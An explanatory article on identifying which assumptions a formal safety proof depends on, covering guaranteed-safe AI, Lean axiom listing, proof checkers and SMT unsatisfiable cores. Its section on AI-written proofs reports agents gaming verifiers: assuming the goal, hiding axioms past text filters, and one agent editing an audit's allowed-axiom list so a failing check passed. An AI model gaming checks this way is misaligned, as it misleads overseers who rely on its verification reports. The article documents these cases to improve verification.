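# Finding which assumptions a safety proof depends on

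## What it means for a guarantee to depend on an assumption

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers have applied it to aircraft controllers, medical devices, operating-system kernels and cryptographic software, and some researchers want to extend it to AI. It produces a guarantee, which is a proved statement that the system has a safety property if certain assumptions hold. An assumption, or premise, is anything the proof takes as true without proving it, such as an axiom of mathematics, a claim about the environment or a modelling choice.

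A proof often lists more assumptions than its conclusion requires, and the tools rarely identify the necessary ones. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, object that programs for verifying security protocols confirm that the stated assumptions are sufficient but do not show which ones the goal requires. In Mittal and Thakkar's model of a repair to Kerberos, a widely deployed login system, one stated assumption turned out to be unnecessary for the client to authenticate the server. A proof can also depend on a false assumption. Ghassabani (2018), in *Inductive Validity Cores*, a dissertation on explaining proofs, warns that engineers can constrain the environment in their model so tightly that the proved system fails in the real one.

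### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee contains a model of the world, which is a mathematical description of the system and whatever it interacts with. The safety property is a statement, in the model's terms, about what must always or never happen. The listed assumptions are those that somebody wrote down individually and can check individually. The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which consists of the logic that determines which steps of reasoning are valid, and the proof checker, compiler and other tools that must work correctly for the proof to count.

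A proof about the messaging app Signal shows these parts at a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how a team directed AI agents to write the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The model of the world is a set of Lean definitions for the processor's instructions, registers and memory, for system calls and for Linux processes. About 1.2 million lines deal with the mathematics of the protocol, and another 5.3 million with whether each instruction in the compiled program matches those definitions. Because the team worked on the compiled program and not its source code, the trusted base does not include a compiler. It does include the description of the processor, so the theorem does not cover a real chip that departs from that description.

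Automated tools usually express the model as a transition system, with a set of states, a rule I that defines where the system may start, and a rule T that defines which steps it may take between states. For a car, a state might hold position, speed and the time since an obstacle appeared. A state is reachable if the system can start there or get there by allowed steps, and a safety property P holds when it is true in every reachable state. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, write T as a conjunction of conditions, T1 to Tn. Each modelling choice is then a separate condition, so a tool can remove one and try the proof again.

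The proof tool is often an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas involving arithmetic and other theories can all be true together. To test whether some assumptions imply a safety property, one gives the solver the assumptions and the negation of the property. If no values satisfy all of these formulas, the property follows. If some values do, the solver returns them as a countermodel, a situation in which the assumptions are true and the property is false. Sometimes the solver stops without an answer, and the guarantee is then neither proved nor disproved.

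### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed applying this scheme to AI systems. They use a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the verifier gets more computing time. They want the world model because harm is an outcome, and without a model of outcomes one can only verify how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs.

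Their definition asks a lot of the world model. It should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification, and where feasible it should err by allowing more behaviour than really occurs. They rank ways of building one on a scale from 0 to 5:

- At level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which people test against models that humans have made.
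- At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full.
- Level 4 consists of formally verified abstractions of physical law.
- Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

The levels are ranked by safety, but the ranking also roughly tracks whether anyone can list the assumptions. At level 1 the assumptions are somewhere in the weights of a neural network, and a person can go through them only from about level 3 up.

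Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount, and that it can represent a human as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. They add that a dangerous AI, one able to carry out elaborate plans reliably, would itself show that accurate models are possible. Finally, they argue that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit".

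The last reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

Explicitness comes in degrees, though, and a model with billions of learned parameters is explicit only in the sense that the parameters are stored in a file. The reply about planning is weaker, because a competent AI planner would show that accurate prediction is possible, but not that anyone can write the predictor down in a form a verifier can handle.

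Later papers mostly treat the world model as the hard part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach under "guaranteed safety by design" and notes that such models are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction of it as they go, for use in verification. It presents a vision, supported by earlier results on learning models with a measurable error.

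The best-known attempt to fund the idea, the Safeguarded AI programme that Dalrymple ran at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed course. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In November 2025 ARIA (2025) announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden the mathematical toolkit instead. It cancelled the part of the programme meant to produce a general-purpose workflow, and its *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. ARIA said it made the change because of how fast frontier AI was advancing, and that its conviction about the vision had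 not changed. But in remarks to The Guardian that appear in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple said that the science needed to assume AI systems are reliable would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure.

### A braking example

Even a fully explicit list leaves open which entries matter, and a small case is enough to show why. A vehicle moves at speed v when its sensors pick up an obstacle. The brakes engage after a reaction time t and then slow the vehicle at a constant rate a. It covers v·t metres before braking and v²/(2a) metres while braking, and the safety property is that the sum does not exceed the sensor range. The engineers list six assumptions:

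- P1: speed v is at most 10 m/s.
- P2: reaction time t is at most 1 s.
- P3: deceleration a is at least 5 m/s².
- P4: sensor range is at least 30 m.
- P5: speed v is at most 8 m/s.
- P6: mass is at most 2,000 kg.

The stopping distance grows with v and t and shrinks as a grows, so it is longest when all three are at their limits. Under P1 to P4, the longest stopping distance is 10·1 + 100/10 = 20 m, well under 30 m. With P5 in place of P1, it is 8 + 6.4 = 14.4 m.

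A sufficient set is a subset of the listed assumptions from which the guarantee still follows; tool builders call it a core. It is minimal if removing any one assumption makes it insufficient. The braking guarantee has exactly two minimal sufficient sets, {P1, P2, P3, P4} and {P2, P3, P4, P5}. In *Inductive Validity Cores for Formal Verification*, Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek sort items into three classes. MUST items belong to every minimal sufficient set, MAY items belong to some but not all, and irrelevant items belong to none. An assumption is load-bearing if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, so both MUST and MAY assumptions are load-bearing. Liberatore's earlier *Redundancy in Logic I* studies a similar question, the "necessary and possible presence" of clauses in the smallest equivalent versions of a formula.

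| Deleted | Countermodel that satisfies the rest | Class |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | none; P5 keeps the distance to 14.4 m | MAY |
| P2 | v = 8, t = 3, a = 5, range 30: needs 30.4 m | MUST |
| P3 | v = 8, t = 1, a = 1, range 30: needs 40 m | MUST |
| P4 | v = 8, t = 1, a = 5, range 14: needs 14.4 m | MUST |
| P5 | none; P1 keeps the distance to 20 m | MAY |
| P6 | none; mass is not in the formula | irrelevant |
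| P1 and P5 | v = 14, t = 1, a = 5, range 30: needs 33.6 m | |

The last row shows why the full method is needed. Someone who deletes the assumptions one at a time, restoring each before trying the next, sees no change for P1, P5 or P6 and may well conclude that all three are unnecessary. Deleting P6 is harmless, but deleting P1 and P5 together leaves the speed without any limit.

*Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores* (Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek) describes a model of a switch that turns on an aircraft device when either of two altimeters reads below a threshold. The property to prove is that the device is on when both altimeters read below the threshold. Two minimal sets of model elements are each sufficient to prove it, one using each altimeter. Three elements, which all concern turning the device off again, belong to neither set.

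### Not needed or not used

"Does the guarantee depend on P5?" can mean four things: whether a particular proof uses P5, whether P5 is in some minimal sufficient set, whether it is in all of them, or whether it is likely to be false. P5 is in some minimal sufficient sets but not all, regardless of the proof. Whether a proof uses P5 varies. An engineer who bounds the speed by P1 never mentions P5. Another might bound the reaction distance with P1 (10 m) and the braking distance with P5 (6.4 m), for a total of 16.4 m. The second proof is valid, but it uses five assumptions where four would be enough.

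A proof can use a hypothesis that the statement it proves does not need. Rado Kirov met this distinction in a Lean exercise that asked him to prove a statement and say which of its hypotheses were needed. He posted about it on the Lean community's chat in July 2025, in a thread titled *a true proof assistant wow moment* (Kirov, 2025). Lean's linter, a program that scans code for likely slips, had marked two hypotheses as unused, and he took that as the answer. Another user, Ruben Van de Velde, asked whether the question was which hypotheses were "not needed or not used". Kirov correctly replied that if his proof does not use a hypothesis, the statement holds without it, but that a better proof might also avoid the two hypotheses his proof did use. He therefore looked for a counterexample and found one in which a set A is empty. He expected the same for B by symmetry.

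A proof can show that an assumption is dispensable, but showing that one is indispensable takes a countermodel. "Dispensable" means only that some proof does without the assumption. P5 is dispensable in that sense but still matters to the guarantee.

### Why adding assumptions never hurts a proof

These definitions rely on monotonicity, which means that if a set of assumptions is sufficient, every set containing it is also sufficient. Ghassabani and colleagues prove this for transition systems. Adding constraints never makes new states reachable, so a property that holds in every reachable state still holds after constraints are added. It follows that every subset of an insufficient set is insufficient.

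A sufficient set is minimal if removing any single member makes it insufficient, because every smaller subset is then insufficient too. An assumption is MUST exactly when deleting it alone from the full list breaks the guarantee. Deleting assumptions one at a time, and restoring each before deleting the next, therefore identifies the MUST assumptions but not the MAY ones. Permanently leaving out each assumption that proves unnecessary produces a single minimal sufficient set, which depends on the order of deletion. Starting with P1 gives {P2, P3, P4, P5}, and starting with P5 gives the other minimal set. Mittal and Thakkar found the same limit in a published method for trimming protocol assumptions, which returns one answer and cannot detect that others exist.

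Monotonicity also links minimal sufficient sets to minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of assumptions whose joint removal leaves the guarantee unproved, while removing only some of them does not. The minimal cut sets of the braking guarantee are {P2}, {P3}, {P4} and {P1, P5}. Writers on solvers call them minimal correction sets, and *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) gives the theorem that connects them to minimal sufficient sets. Each minimal sufficient set contains at least one member of every minimal cut set, and removing any assumption from it would leave some cut set unrepresented. The same is true with the roles exchanged.

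An assumption is in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it is in some minimal cut set. Suppose P1 is in the minimal sufficient set M = {P1, P2, P3, P4}. Removing P1 and everything outside M, which is P5 and P6, leaves {P2, P3, P4}. That is insufficient, so the removed assumptions contain a minimal cut set. Every cut set includes a member of M, and P1 is the only member removed, so this minimal cut set includes P1. In this example it is {P1, P5}. Conversely, because {P1, P5} is a minimal cut set, removing only P5 leaves a sufficient set, which contains a minimal sufficient set. That minimal sufficient set must include P1, because otherwise the guarantee would still hold after P1 was removed too.

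In security protocols, attacks serve as countermodels. In an example from Mittal and Thakkar, B sends A a fresh random number, A signs it and returns it, and B wants to be sure it has just spoken with A. The candidate assumptions are that A's signing key is secret, that B's signing key is secret and that the number is fresh. An adversary with A's key can forge the reply, and one who sees a number repeated can replay an old reply. A third attack uses both stolen keys, so keeping either key secret would stop it. But A's key must already be secret to prevent the forgery, so the secrecy of B's key is irrelevant to the goal.

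Monotonicity holds even when an added assumption contradicts the others. Suppose somebody adds P7, "speed is at least 12 m/s", which contradicts P1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the proof still succeeds, but vacuously. The pairs {P1, P7} and {P5, P7} become minimal sufficient sets. Now no assumption is in all the sets, and P2, P3 and P4 move from MUST to MAY. Ghassabani notes that an empty MUST class can mean that designers implemented a requirement in several ways, as expected in a fault-tolerant system. It can also mean that the list of assumptions contradicts itself.

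The classes also depend on how the engineers divide the list. If they write P1 and P4 as a single line, "speed at most 10 m/s and range at least 30 m", that line is MUST because of the range. Since it also includes the speed limit, P5 becomes irrelevant. Asking for the most general condition that makes the system safe doesn't help, because that condition just restates the property. Ghassabani and colleagues point this out for transition systems, where the condition is that the system starts in any state that satisfies the property and moves to any other that does. In the braking example, the condition is "the vehicle stops within its sensor range".

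### Deleting an assumption and denying it

Deleting P1 means no longer relying on it, so the speed may be anything the other assumptions allow, including 6 m/s. Asserting that P1 is false is different, because it adds a new assumption, v > 10. If P5 is still on the list, the new assumption produces a contradiction and another vacuous proof. Even if P5 is also removed, v > 10 does not necessarily cause an accident. At 12 m/s, with the other limits unchanged, the vehicle needs 12 + 14.4 = 26.4 m and stops in time. The property first fails just above 13 m/s.

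If the full list of assumptions implies safety but the list without P3 does not, there is a countermodel, a case where the other assumptions hold but safety fails. P3 must be false in every such case, since otherwise the full list would hold and imply safety. But P3 can also be false when the system is safe. Deceleration of 4 m/s² violates P3, yet a vehicle at 10 m/s still stops safely in 22.5 m. When a MUST assumption is false, the proof no longer guarantees safety, but the system may still be safe.

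### How likely an assumption is to be false

Logic alone cannot settle whether each assumption will hold in practice, which may be the most important question for the engineers. P3 and P4 are both MUST, but a wet road can make P3 false on any afternoon, while a bench test may settle P4 for years. For AI systems the evidence is harder to get. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, that their safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can spread into unsafe decisions and persist through updates.

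Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for doubt about the world model in a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, one should expect it to do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is only about 37%, even though the proof has no gap. The bound also depends on ε, which somebody has to estimate.

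Logical redundancy can give less protection than it appears to. The proof goes through with either P1 or P5, but P5 cannot back up P1, because a vehicle that breaks the 10 m/s limit has also broken the 8 m/s limit. The two altimeters are a better case, provided they do not fail for the same reason. Conversely, P6 can matter even though the proof does not use it. This mass limit could be the reason anybody believed P3, since a van loaded to 3,000 kg may not manage 5 m/s².

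## Listing the axioms and unproved assumptions behind a proof

The question "does the guarantee depend on P5?" can mean four things. The easiest to settle is whether a particular proof uses P5, and proof assistants have a command for checking this. A proof assistant is a program that lets people write proofs and checks every step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. In Lean and Rocq, the author's commands build a proof term, a single formal expression containing the whole argument, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it.

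A proof term names every theorem, definition and axiom that it relies on, so the proof assistant can find the axioms by following the names:

1. It looks up the theorem's statement and proof term and collects every name in them.
2. It looks up each of those names and collects the names in their statements, definitions and proofs, skipping any it has already visited.
3. When it reaches a name that somebody declared as an axiom, it adds that name to the list.
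4. It stops when no unvisited names remain.

Rocq normally seals finished proofs so that later proofs cannot depend on their details. According to the documentation of Rocq's *Module Assumptions*, the search for assumptions looks inside sealed proofs. This is necessary because a sealed proof can still use axioms.

### A short example in Lean

In the braking example, a vehicle with a one-second reaction time covers v metres before its brakes engage. Suppose v is a whole number and the engineers want to prove that this distance is within the 30 m sensor range.

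```lean
axiom v : Nat
axiom P1 : v ≤ 10

theorem inRange : v ≤ 30 := Nat.le_trans P1 (by decide)
theorem tighter : v ≤ 5 := sorry
theorem relay : v ≤ 6 := Nat.le_trans tighter (by decide)
theorem general (w : Nat) (h : w ≤ 10) : w ≤ 30 :=
  Nat.le_trans h (by decide)
```

`Nat.le_trans` chains two inequalities, and `by decide` does the remaining arithmetic, such as checking that 10 ≤ 30. The command `#print axioms inRange` lists P1 and v, because the code declares both as axioms. For `relay` it lists v and `sorryAx`, although the proof of `relay` does not contain the word `sorry`. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains that `sorry` closes any open step without an argument, that the file compiles with a warning, and that every theorem that relies on that step depends on the constant `sorryAx`.

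Lean reports that `general` does not depend on any axioms, yet the theorem relies on the speed limit just as much as `inRange` does. The limit is now the hypothesis h in the theorem's statement, and `#print axioms` does not report hypotheses, so a reader has to look for the assumption in the statement. Anyone who applies `general` to a real vehicle must supply a proof of h.

| Entry in the list | Meaning |
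|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal |
| `Classical.choice` | If a type has a member, one can pick a member |
| `Quot.sound` | Elements that a relation links become equal once one groups them by that relation |
| `sorryAx` | Some step, here or in a theorem this one uses, has no proof |
| `Lean.trustCompiler`, or a name containing `_native` | The proof accepts the result of compiled code |
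| Anything else | Somebody declared an axiom, and the theorem holds only if it is acceptable |

The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, describes `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` as standard and benign. Lean derives the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) from all three together, so a proof that needs only that law still depends on all three, as most proofs do. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) reports the output of `#print axioms` for the 175 Lean declarations behind its claims. Of these, 11 depend on no axioms and the other 164 depend only on the three axioms above, with 154 depending on all three. The command does not list the premises of the paper's model, which are in the theorems' hypotheses or in empirical inputs that the paper cites.

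### Finding out why an axiom is on the list

The list of axioms does not show which step brought each one in. Batteries, an extension library for Lean, has a command, `#print dependents`, that takes an axiom and lists the theorems in the file that depend on it. Beside each theorem, it names the results used directly in the proof that also depend on the axiom. In the library's example, `bar` and `bar'` both state that 1 either equals 1 or does not. The proof of `bar'` applies a theorem `foo`, which uses the law of excluded middle, while an automatic simplifier proves `bar`. For the axiom `Classical.choice`, the command traces `bar'` to `foo` and `foo` to the excluded middle, and it leaves out `bar`.

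The two theorems have the same statement, so that statement does not need `Classical.choice`, but the list for `bar'` does not show this. The printed axioms are sufficient to prove the statement, but some may be unnecessary, just as the braking proof that relied on both P1 and P5 used one more assumption than it needed.

Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`, which prints "Closed under the global context" when it finds nothing to report. Rocq normally checks that recursive functions terminate and that inductive definitions are well formed, but users can switch these checks off. Doing so can make a contradiction provable without any axiom, so `Print Assumptions` reports both axioms and definitions that relied on a disabled check. `Print Opaque Dependencies` also lists the opaque theorems the proof relied on, which helps locate the source of an unexpected axiom.

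Isabelle does not store full proof terms by default, but it records what each theorem relied on. The `thm_deps` command lists the facts that a proof used directly. The `thm_oracles` command searches both direct and indirect dependencies for oracles, which are procedures (including `sorry`) whose results Isabelle accepts as theorems without deriving them. Axioms declared in a theory are not oracles, so a proof may depend on added axioms even if `thm_oracles` finds nothing.

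### Trusting compiled code

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. Lean's kernel can calculate by unfolding definitions, but this is slow, so the `native_decide` tactic (a tactic is a command that builds part of a proof) compiles the calculation, runs it and accepts the answer. The proof then depends on the compiler being correct. Up to Lean 4.28.0, every proof that used `native_decide` listed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, so a reader could see that a proof relied on compiled code but not which computation it relied on.

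Lean 4.29.0 replaced this arrangement in 2026. The tactic now runs the computation and declares a separate axiom that this computation returns true, as Breitner (2026) explained in *Heads up*, a post to Lean's community chat. Where a proof's axiom list used to include `Lean.trustCompiler`, it now includes an entry such as `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, and clicking the name in the editor leads to the tactic that added it.

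Under the old arrangement, the list of axioms could be incomplete. Wieser (2025) showed in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* that a proof of a false statement could depend on a custom axiom through native evaluation while the list contained only a general compiler axiom. Wieser added that a theorem could also appear not to depend on `sorry` when it relied on an unfinished proof in the same way. In *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, Hanson (2026) recalled that an earlier version of the tracking had left ways to use native computation without Lean recording it.

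The separate axioms proved useful in September 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a function for cutting up text whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. Native evaluation supported one answer and ordinary evaluation the other. This contradiction allowed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean marked as checked. `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and one more, which named the native computation, so anyone who read the list had grounds to reject the proof.

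### Lean's ladder of checks

Lean's manual ranks its checks by how much dishonesty they can withstand.

| Check | What it adds | What the reader still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this proof, and it contains no `sorry` | Imported files, including any unfinished proofs in them |
| `#print axioms` | Finds unfinished proofs and custom axioms anywhere in the chain | Honest library authors |
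| `lean4checker` | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel, and so finds theorems that code slipped past it | That nobody corrupted the stored files or altered the meaning of the statement |
| `comparator` with an independent checker | Withstands deliberate attacks on the statement, the kernel's data or the computer | A short list of remaining assumptions |

The developers of Lean wrote `comparator` for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. According to the *Comparator* page on Reservoir, the judge writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and a list of permitted axioms. The tool builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox that limits what the code can reach, and exports both in a plain format. It then checks that every definition the statement uses is the same in both files, checks the proof's axioms against the permitted list and replays the proof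 in Lean's kernel. The judge can also have Nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, replay it. A proof that uses native computation fails if the judge permits only Lean's three standard axioms.

The tool is much less reliable when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a solver asked to replace a blank with "true" or "false" to match the Riemann hypothesis can instead fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the match trivially. According to the documentation, every such solution should therefore have an additional reviewer, possibly human.

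The manual lists the assumptions that remain after this check: Lean's logic is sound, the tool and its sandbox work, no bug affects all the checkers at once, and the statement in the challenge file means what people take it to mean. Independent checkers were scarce for a time. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a Lean checker written in Lean, reports that the rewrite from Lean 3 to Lean 4 made the old external checkers unusable and let some soundness bugs into the kernel.

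In July 2026, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) release notes credited Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a kernel bug that let hostile code prove anything. The code had to run inside the kernel's own process, which `comparator` prevents. Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes described a worse bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that worked even through `comparator`. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, since fixed. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, so two checkers can accept the same invalid proof without sharing a bug.

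The worse bug had already let Kumar produce, with AI assistance, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* dates the disproof, which contained no `sorry`, to 25 July. Listing axioms does not help here, because a kernel error is in the trusted base and is not an axiom.

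### Unproved assumptions in program verifiers

Dafny, Verus and GNATprove check programs against written contracts, mostly by passing formulas to an SMT solver. A contract has preconditions, which must hold when the code is called, and postconditions, which must then hold when it returns. These tools usually produce no proof term to search, so they report assumptions in other ways. The `dafny audit` command scans a program for constructs that admit a fact without proof, such as `assume` statements, lemmas with no body and contracts on external code. It lists these constructs whether or not any particular proof relied on them.

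Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, tracks which properties depend on others. If the proof of one property relies on another that hasn't been proved, Frama-C marks the first "valid under hypothesis" and changes the mark once the second is proved.

GNATprove verifies programs in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language, one subprogram at a time. When one subprogram calls another, GNATprove assumes that the called subprogram satisfies its contract. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* describes the `--assumptions` switch for programs that also contain C, assembly or Ada code that GNATprove cannot analyse. With this switch, the tool lists the facts about called subprograms that remain unproved: that a subprogram touches only the data it declares, runs without errors, or satisfies its postcondition. A team can then cover these by testing or review. The list leaves out assumptions about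 the code that calls the verified part, although the proof also assumes that this code satisfies the preconditions.

Engineers can also add assumptions themselves, with a reason in plain text. In one of AdaCore's examples, the assumption is that a clock counter cannot overflow because the device never runs for long enough. GNATprove uses the assumed fact without checking the reason. An unproved assertion can also act as an assumption. If a program asserts the same property twice in a row, GNATprove may fail to prove the first assertion and then report the second as proved, because it considers only executions that passed the first. A reviewer who wrongly accepts an unproved check can therefore hide failures that come after it.

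AdaCore's manual also lists general assumptions that a team must examine regardless of what the switch reports. For example, a proof assumes that the stack and heap are large enough, that the compiler and hardware follow the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and that values from external devices are valid.

### Proofs written by AI

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, whose code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group, even if no one intends to deceive. The practical reason, according to *TLA-Verus* (2026), is that an agent whose goal is to pass verification can misuse constructs that let an author assume a fact without proof. These constructs also have legitimate uses, such as describing hardware. If an agent uses one to assume that the program is correct,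 Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, reports zero errors.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes adding assumptions as a common pattern of cheating, and shows a program written by a language model that ends by assuming the postcondition it had to prove. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists absurd custom axioms among the tricks its developers guard against, along with replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name. A list of the proof's axioms would reveal a custom axiom but not a replaced theorem, so `comparator` also compares the theorem statements.

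A filter that searches source text for forbidden constructs can miss unproved assumptions. In an example from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model's Dafny program verified only because it contained `assume false`, from which anything follows. After a separate audit rejected the program, the model considered whether an ordinary `assume` would pass, since the list of forbidden constructs named only `assume false`. Text searches also fail in Lean. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of Lean checking tools, reports that the coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted benchmark solutions that built normally but reached their goal by a workaround. One solution created an axiom without the whole word "axiom" appearing in the file. The *AXLE* tools reject a demonstration with a similarly disguised axiom because they compare the axioms the proof uses with a list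 of allowed ones.

These individual cases don't show how often such problems occur, and there is some contrary evidence. *ProofGate* reports that an audit of 635 published proofs written by two AI systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, found no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the standard ones and those for compiled code. Published proofs are a favourable sample, though, because developers have good reason to filter proofs before publishing them.

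### Assumptions that move into the statement

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of the problem. It describes how AI agents under human supervision wrote a 126,367-line Lean proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory in 63 days. The finished proof depends only on Lean's standard axioms. An early draft of the main theorem also compiled, but it took as a hypothesis a bundle of data that already contained the conclusion. Its proof extracted the conclusion from the bundle and never used the condition that the theorem was supposed to be about.

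An axiom audit does not detect an assumption stated as a hypothesis, as Lu and colleagues point out. In April, an agent's contribution left a premise unproved, which introduced a `sorryAx`. The team's first repair made the premise an explicit hypothesis and added an automatic axiom audit. This was more honest than a hidden `sorry`, but it also removed the premise from the list of axioms.

For a while, the count of unfinished steps understated the remaining work. On 29 April the main theorem contained the only remaining `sorry`, yet 114 of the 283 target declarations still had unsettled statements, proofs or dependencies. When the team restored the intended statements in May, the count rose from one to ten before it fell to zero. To catch assumptions in statements, Lu and colleagues added a scanner that flags hypotheses resembling the conclusion and another that flags names such as "Bridge",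 "Package" and "Assumptions". When run on old versions of the code, the name scanner flagged 63 declarations in the 6 May version and none in versions from 11 May onward. Both scanners rely on surface signs, so a disguised hypothesis with an innocuous name could pass, and human reviewers continued to read the statements.

On 20 May, an agent working on a failing check added the `sorry` dependency to the audit's list of expected axioms, and the check then passed. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and the altered list never reached the main version. Lu and colleagues found no other instance, but this one is reason enough to keep the list where the agent cannot edit it, as `comparator` does.

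Definitions can also make a theorem empty. In one draft, the theorem to be proved was that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a matrix expression. The draft defined the sum as that expression, so the equation held by definition and no assumptions appeared.

Some added hypotheses are legitimate because the theorem is false without them. The final theorem requires a sampling parameter k to be greater than 0, a condition missing from the published version. Lu and colleagues found that with polynomials of degree zero, the published statement allowed k = 0, which makes its error bound zero, and they constructed a counterexample in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. Listing the axioms could not have shown that the condition was needed, because the list is the same with or without it.

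## Unsatisfiable cores: extracting the premises a solver used

Lu and colleagues had to construct a counterexample to learn that their theorem needed k > 0. When an SMT solver can decide the whole question, a program can check whether a premise is needed by removing it and running the solver again. The solver returns either a new proof or a countermodel.

The solver proves a claim by showing that the premises and the negated claim cannot all be true. For the braking example, it receives P1 to P6 and the statement that the stopping distance exceeds the sensor range. An unsatisfiable core is any subset of this input whose statements cannot all be true. The premises in a core contradict the negated claim on their own, so they form a sufficient set.

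### A switch for every premise

Solvers break each formula into many small clauses, so a core made of those clauses would mean little to an engineer. The usual remedy is to give each premise a Boolean switch, called an activation literal or selector variable. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) describes replacing a constraint C with "either y is false or C holds", where y is the switch. The new formula enforces C when y is true and has no effect when y is false.

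In SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers, the braking example looks like this once the variables are declared (r is the sensor range and m the mass):

```lisp
(assert (and (>= v 0) (>= t 0) (> a 0)))        ; no switch
(assert (=> s1 (<= v 10)))                      ; P1
(assert (=> s2 (<= t 1)))                       ; P2
(assert (=> s3 (>= a 5)))                       ; P3
(assert (=> s4 (>= r 30)))                      ; P4
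(assert (=> s5 (<= v 8)))                       ; P5
(assert (=> s6 (<= m 2000)))                    ; P6
(assert (> (+ (* v t) (/ (* v v) (* 2 a))) r))  ; negated claim
(check-sat-assuming (s1 s2 s3 s4 s5 s6))
(get-unsat-assumptions)
```

The second-to-last line turns on all six switches and checks whether any values satisfy all the constraints. None do, and the last line returns the switches that the refutation used. A smaller set of premises can be tested by repeating the check with fewer switches on, while everything else stays loaded. One switch can control any number of clauses, which helps because a single premise often compiles into many. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* covers this grouped variant.

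A core can contain only premises that have switches. The first line above includes v ≥ 0 but has no switch, so v ≥ 0 never appears in a core, even though the guarantee fails without it. For example, with v = −100, t = 1 and a = 5, the stopping-distance formula gives 900 m. That formula, which assumes that the brakes slow the vehicle at a constant rate, never appears in a core either.

### Why the first core is often too big

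*Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications*, by Torlak, Chang and Jackson, describes how to extract a core from a solver's steps. The solver repeatedly derives a new clause from two others, one containing a variable and the other containing its negation. If it derives the empty clause, the input is contradictory. Tracing the steps back from the empty clause gives the original clauses used to derive it, which form the core.

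The same derivation would work without the other premises, so the core is sufficient. It need not be minimal, because the solver stops at the first contradiction it reaches, and the derivation of that contradiction may use unnecessary premises. In the braking example, the solver might find the proof that uses both P1 and P5.

Torlak and colleagues noted in 2008 that solvers for Boolean formulas do not generally return minimal cores, because finding them takes too much computation. Z3 and cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers, also leave minimisation off by default, but users can turn it on.

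### Deleting premises one at a time

The simplest way to get a minimal sufficient set is to try deleting each premise in turn:

```text
K = all premises                     (already proved sufficient)
for each premise p in the list:
    if the solver finds "K without p, plus the negated claim" unsatisfiable:
        K = K without p
return K
```

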